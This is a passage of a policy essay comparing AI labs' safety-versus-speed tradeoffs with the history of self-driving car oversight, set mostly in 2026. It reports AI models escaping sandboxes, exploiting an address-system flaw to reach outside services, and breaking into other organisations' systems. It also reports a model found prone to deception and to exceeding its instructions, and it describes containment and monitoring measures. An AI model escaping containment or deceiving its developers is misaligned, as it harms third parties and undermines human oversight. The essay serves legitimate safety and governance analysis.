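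Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

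The reasoning behind these clauses is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents little. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each poorly guarded model adds to the risk. If two laboratories with poor safeguards each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent, nearly double the risk from one laboratory alone.

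Self-driving companies have no such clause in their permits. California's DMV does not lower its requirements for one company because another drives badly.

### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

OpenAI did not use its rivals' conduct as a reason to keep going in the second half of 2026. It repeatedly slowed down:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | During a security evaluation, a breach reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
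| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had slowed the scaling of its models and paused some training |
| 20 September | It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models |
| 28 September | It confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | It resumed training |
| November | It released GPT-6.2 Astra |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for slowing down: early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, training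 in which a model learns from rewards.

The September pause lasted 11 days. It followed the discovery that experimental models had used a flaw in the internet's address system to reach outside services, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that OpenAI then ended live internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

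GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

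OpenAI made these decisions before a regulator forced it to, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways in the spring. But the first slowdown came only after a model had reached another company's systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If the report is right, OpenAI resembled Uber, which went back to putting two people in each test car only after one of the cars had killed someone.

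### What the delay cost OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released Astra's successor in November, so customers waited at most two months for a new model. Even under Gan's assumption about the value of a head start, a two-month delay would lower a laboratory's chance of beating an equal rival only from 50 percent to about 46 percent.

Investors did not obviously punish OpenAI after it shelved the model. Basu notes that the next day, news outlets reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI might not get that valuation, but it does not appear to be in trouble.

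OpenAI may lose more by delaying its stock market listing. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic listed on 19 November and sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI could still raise money privately. It may also have had other reasons to wait, so it's hard to say how much of the delay was due to safety.

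Monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs, and OpenAI expected its new monitoring to need about 20 percent as much as the work it monitored. Computing power was already scarce. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September so that it could serve existing ones. Safety work can therefore reduce the number of paying customers a company can serve, even when it doesn't delay a release.

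These setbacks are small compared with Uber's nine months without road tests or Cruise's loss of its permits. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to start again, and its most capable models were idle for less than two weeks in September. A year-long pause would be a much more severe test of the fear of falling behind. Nobody can tell what consequences an incident involving GPT-6.1 Astra would have had if OpenAI had released the model.

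### Proposals to slow down together

Statements by AI laboratories' staff and leaders in 2026 fit fairly well with the models in which each firm races only because it expects the others to race. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. Lehane wrote that laboratories needed shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

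Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation in November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposal's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the laboratories with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. Under the speed limit, a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

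A slowdown can also protect whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was "currently winning" and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

The companies have so far agreed to less than any of this. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

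1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements and, as Gan notes, has no penalties. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so nobody outside the company gains the power to stop a training run. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

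### Whether being first has paid in AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and was the first company to attract a mass market for a general-purpose chatbot. Meta had already put one online that August, BlenderBot 3, so in Golder and Tellis's terms OpenAI was closer to an early leader than a pioneer.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It opened Claude to customers in March 2023. Google, which had invented the transformer, the design all these chatbots use, also held back and then hurried. In February 2023 an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a telescope, and Alphabet, its parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

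OpenAI's early lead lasted longest with consumers. In October 2025 it reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, while Google reported 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so the gap was wider than the difference between these figures. People may stay with an app because they are used to it and it stores their earlier conversations.

Business customers were much less loyal. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent by mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 percent to 32 percent. Menlo had an interest in that conclusion, but such a shift is plausible because a company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code.

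OpenAI also lost its clear lead in quality. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook the year-old GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Google's models took first place at several points in 2025. This is consistent with Vickers's finding that the lead can change hands in a sequence of races when competition is gentler.

By autumn 2026 Anthropic, the later entrant, was doing at least as well commercially as OpenAI. Karpf credits Anthropic with two consecutive profitable quarters and with "beating OpenAI at its own game". The stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, more than the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI had sought in September.

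Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and has so far lost little by it. But it followed OpenAI by less than four months and has spent heavily to stay at the front ever since. Its success suggests that a short delay need not be ruinous, though it is much weaker evidence about a laboratory that falls two years behind.

### Who can halt a model

A robotaxi company knows which agency can take its cars off the road and roughly what that agency requires, but oversight of US AI laboratories is less clear. Lehane acknowledges that laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, and Jackson argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a dangerous model.

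Nevertheless, according to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had set up a voluntary review of new models, but the government kept the terms confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish them.

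European law is more explicit. The European Commission can seek to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and can fine a company that does not comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company therefore has two sets of rules, one for legal compliance and another that can go beyond the law.

For autonomous vehicle companies, the main commercial deterrent to shortcuts was the length of a suspension. An AI laboratory that expects no suspension will underestimate L, the cost of a serious accident, and one that expects an arbitrary suspension can't reduce the risk much by testing carefully. Clear rules would give laboratories a better reason to be careful, but legislators may not write them in time, because AI is changing far faster than policy. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program at all four years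 earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI companies.

Also, a company can withdraw a model only while it runs on the company's own computers. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can keep using it.

### How visible and local the harm is

When a self-driving car hits someone, there are witnesses, a police report and often a video. An AI failure may leave nothing for a bystander to notice, and the AI incidents of 2026 mostly became public because companies disclosed them. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta reported an incident of its own.

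Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to NHTSA, compared self-driving cars with language models in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). Cummings argued that automation replaces human errors in driving with human errors in programming, and that both kinds of AI fail in ways that are hard to predict because they estimate what is likely without understanding the situation. Cummings considered a language model's mistakes less dangerous because the model might produce nonsense, while a car could kill someone. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but it fits less well now that models can break into computer systems.

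Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class car crashes as individual or local harm, at the opposite end of their scale from harms humanity could never recover from. Most AI incidents so far are nearer the local end, because companies could repair the damage.

Car companies can also compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, but AI laboratories have no comparable rate for catastrophes. Suppose a laboratory has released 20 major models without a catastrophe, and the risk was the same each time. It could be 95 percent confident only that the risk was below about 14 percent per release, since a laboratory facing a 14 percent risk would still get through 20 releases safely about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Even that overstates how much the record shows about the next release, because each new model is more capable than the last.

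Near misses are more informative, as the phone violations were at Uber. If a model escapes a sandbox without doing damage, the laboratory learns that its controls are weak before anyone gets hurt. Laboratories can collect a lot of this evidence if they look for it. OpenAI now monitors every step its Astra model takes, according to Lehane. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that the company's strongest models continually test the containment around new ones, and that the company can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

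### Who gains after an accident

Waymo took over much of the market that Cruise left. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, OpenAI and Google could serve Anthropic's customers for almost three weeks. A careful laboratory might therefore expect to benefit if regulators act against only a careless one.

That expectation weakens if every laboratory has the same problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026, so a customer worried about one company could not easily find a rival that had disclosed none. The political response also covered the whole group, as China's permit freeze did after Baidu's outage.

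In the worst case, an accident would leave even a careful laboratory with nothing to gain. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that laboratories are more likely to cooperate when they would all lose heavily by not cooperating. They list other conditions too, including trust and a limited loss for a company that holds back when others don't. The prospect of a shared disaster may not be enough on its own. In the two-firm example, both firms may race even when an accident destroys the prize.

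### How fast followers copy

Followers have caught up faster in AI than in driving. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its weights. Waymo's lead over Tesla in driverless service lasted more than five years. A driverless service needs cars with sensors, permits and a depot in each city, while a laboratory can offer a new model to customers in most of the world within hours.

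Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, acknowledge that AI might have no first-mover advantage, since followers can benefit from the leader's work as they do in other industries. They mostly analyse the more pessimistic case, in which the advantage is at least moderate, and expect less of a race to the bottom on safety if the advantage is weak.

Gan considers the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. In the model, the laboratories slow to the pace they would choose together. Real companies fall well short of this because they publish late and keep some of their work private.

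Fast copying also reduces the safety benefit of delaying a release. Lehane expects models from around the world, including ones with published weights, to approach the capabilities of today's most advanced models. When they do, a laboratory that delayed its own release for safety reasons will have gained only a few months. Those months may still be useful if banks and hospitals use them to fix their software.

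### Whether leads grow when AI does the research

The best reason to think AI is different from driving is that it can help build better AI. Waymo's cars collect data, but they don't design the next car. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Lehane said in September that this was "not happening today", although AI agents could already do some research tasks that take skilled people several days.

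Suppose two laboratories are three months apart and both double their models' capability every six months. The leader's model is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI researchers shorten the doubling time to one month for both, the leader's model becomes eight times as capable. The follower still reaches each level three months later, but the leader can do much more in that time.

In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, and then three more months to finish. A rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway when the leader finished. Such acceleration could make a small lead decisive, as in the first model by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues.

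The result holds only if the follower learns nothing from the leader. Published papers, departing employees, stolen files and the leader's own products all help a follower catch up. But a leader might keep its best model private and use it only for research. A follower could then neither copy the model nor know how far behind it was.

Gan's scenario also puts three quarters of the danger in those last three months. If that is right, a shortcut would be most tempting when it was most likely to cause a disaster.

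### Reasons to hurry

Amodei's belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years resembles RAND's argument that more people will die if self-driving cars are delayed. As with cars, a delay by the whole field could postpone the benefits, but if one laboratory takes two extra months while its rivals continue, patients may lose little.

Defence against attackers is a more immediate reason for speed. Lehane describes a limited period in which organisations can use the newest AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. A careful laboratory that waits too long could leave those organisations unprepared. But it might be able to give a new model to a few defenders first, much as a robotaxi company starts with a few cars.

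Rivalry between countries makes restraint harder, because an American regulator can't suspend a Chinese laboratory. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American sprint to get there first could provoke it to race. They favour both cooperation and safety work that the United States can do alone.

These are reasons to value speed, and some are stronger than any the self-driving companies could offer. But none shows that skipping a particular test makes the technology arrive sooner. A laboratory also loses time when it has to shut down training to find out how a model reached the internet, as OpenAI did in September.

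### Harm that nobody can repair

After Elaine Herzberg's death, Uber changed its software and staffing, and other companies could learn from the NTSB's report. Grey and Segerie point out that people can't learn from an existential catastrophe and then build better safeguards. Rendall and colleagues likewise treat losing control of superhuman AI as a danger that earlier arms races did not have, because the AI might end up in charge no matter which country built it.

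According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus.

A company's financial loss from a catastrophe is limited to what the company is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory is worth $1.5 trillion, being first would add $1 trillion, and a shortcut raises its chance of being first by 5 percentage points. The expected gain is $50 billion, so a laboratory counting only its own possible loss would accept the shortcut if it raised the chance of a catastrophe by less than 3.3 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and each life were valued at only $1 million, the gain would justify the shortcut only if it raised that chance by less than about 1 in 160,000.

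No laboratory can measure a risk that small. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI treats the rigorous safety cases of aviation and nuclear power as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. Waymo could start with safety drivers on a few suburban streets and add cars as the evidence improved. A laboratory can also release a model in stages, but if the danger is that the model escapes during training, the laboratory needs good evidence before the first stage.
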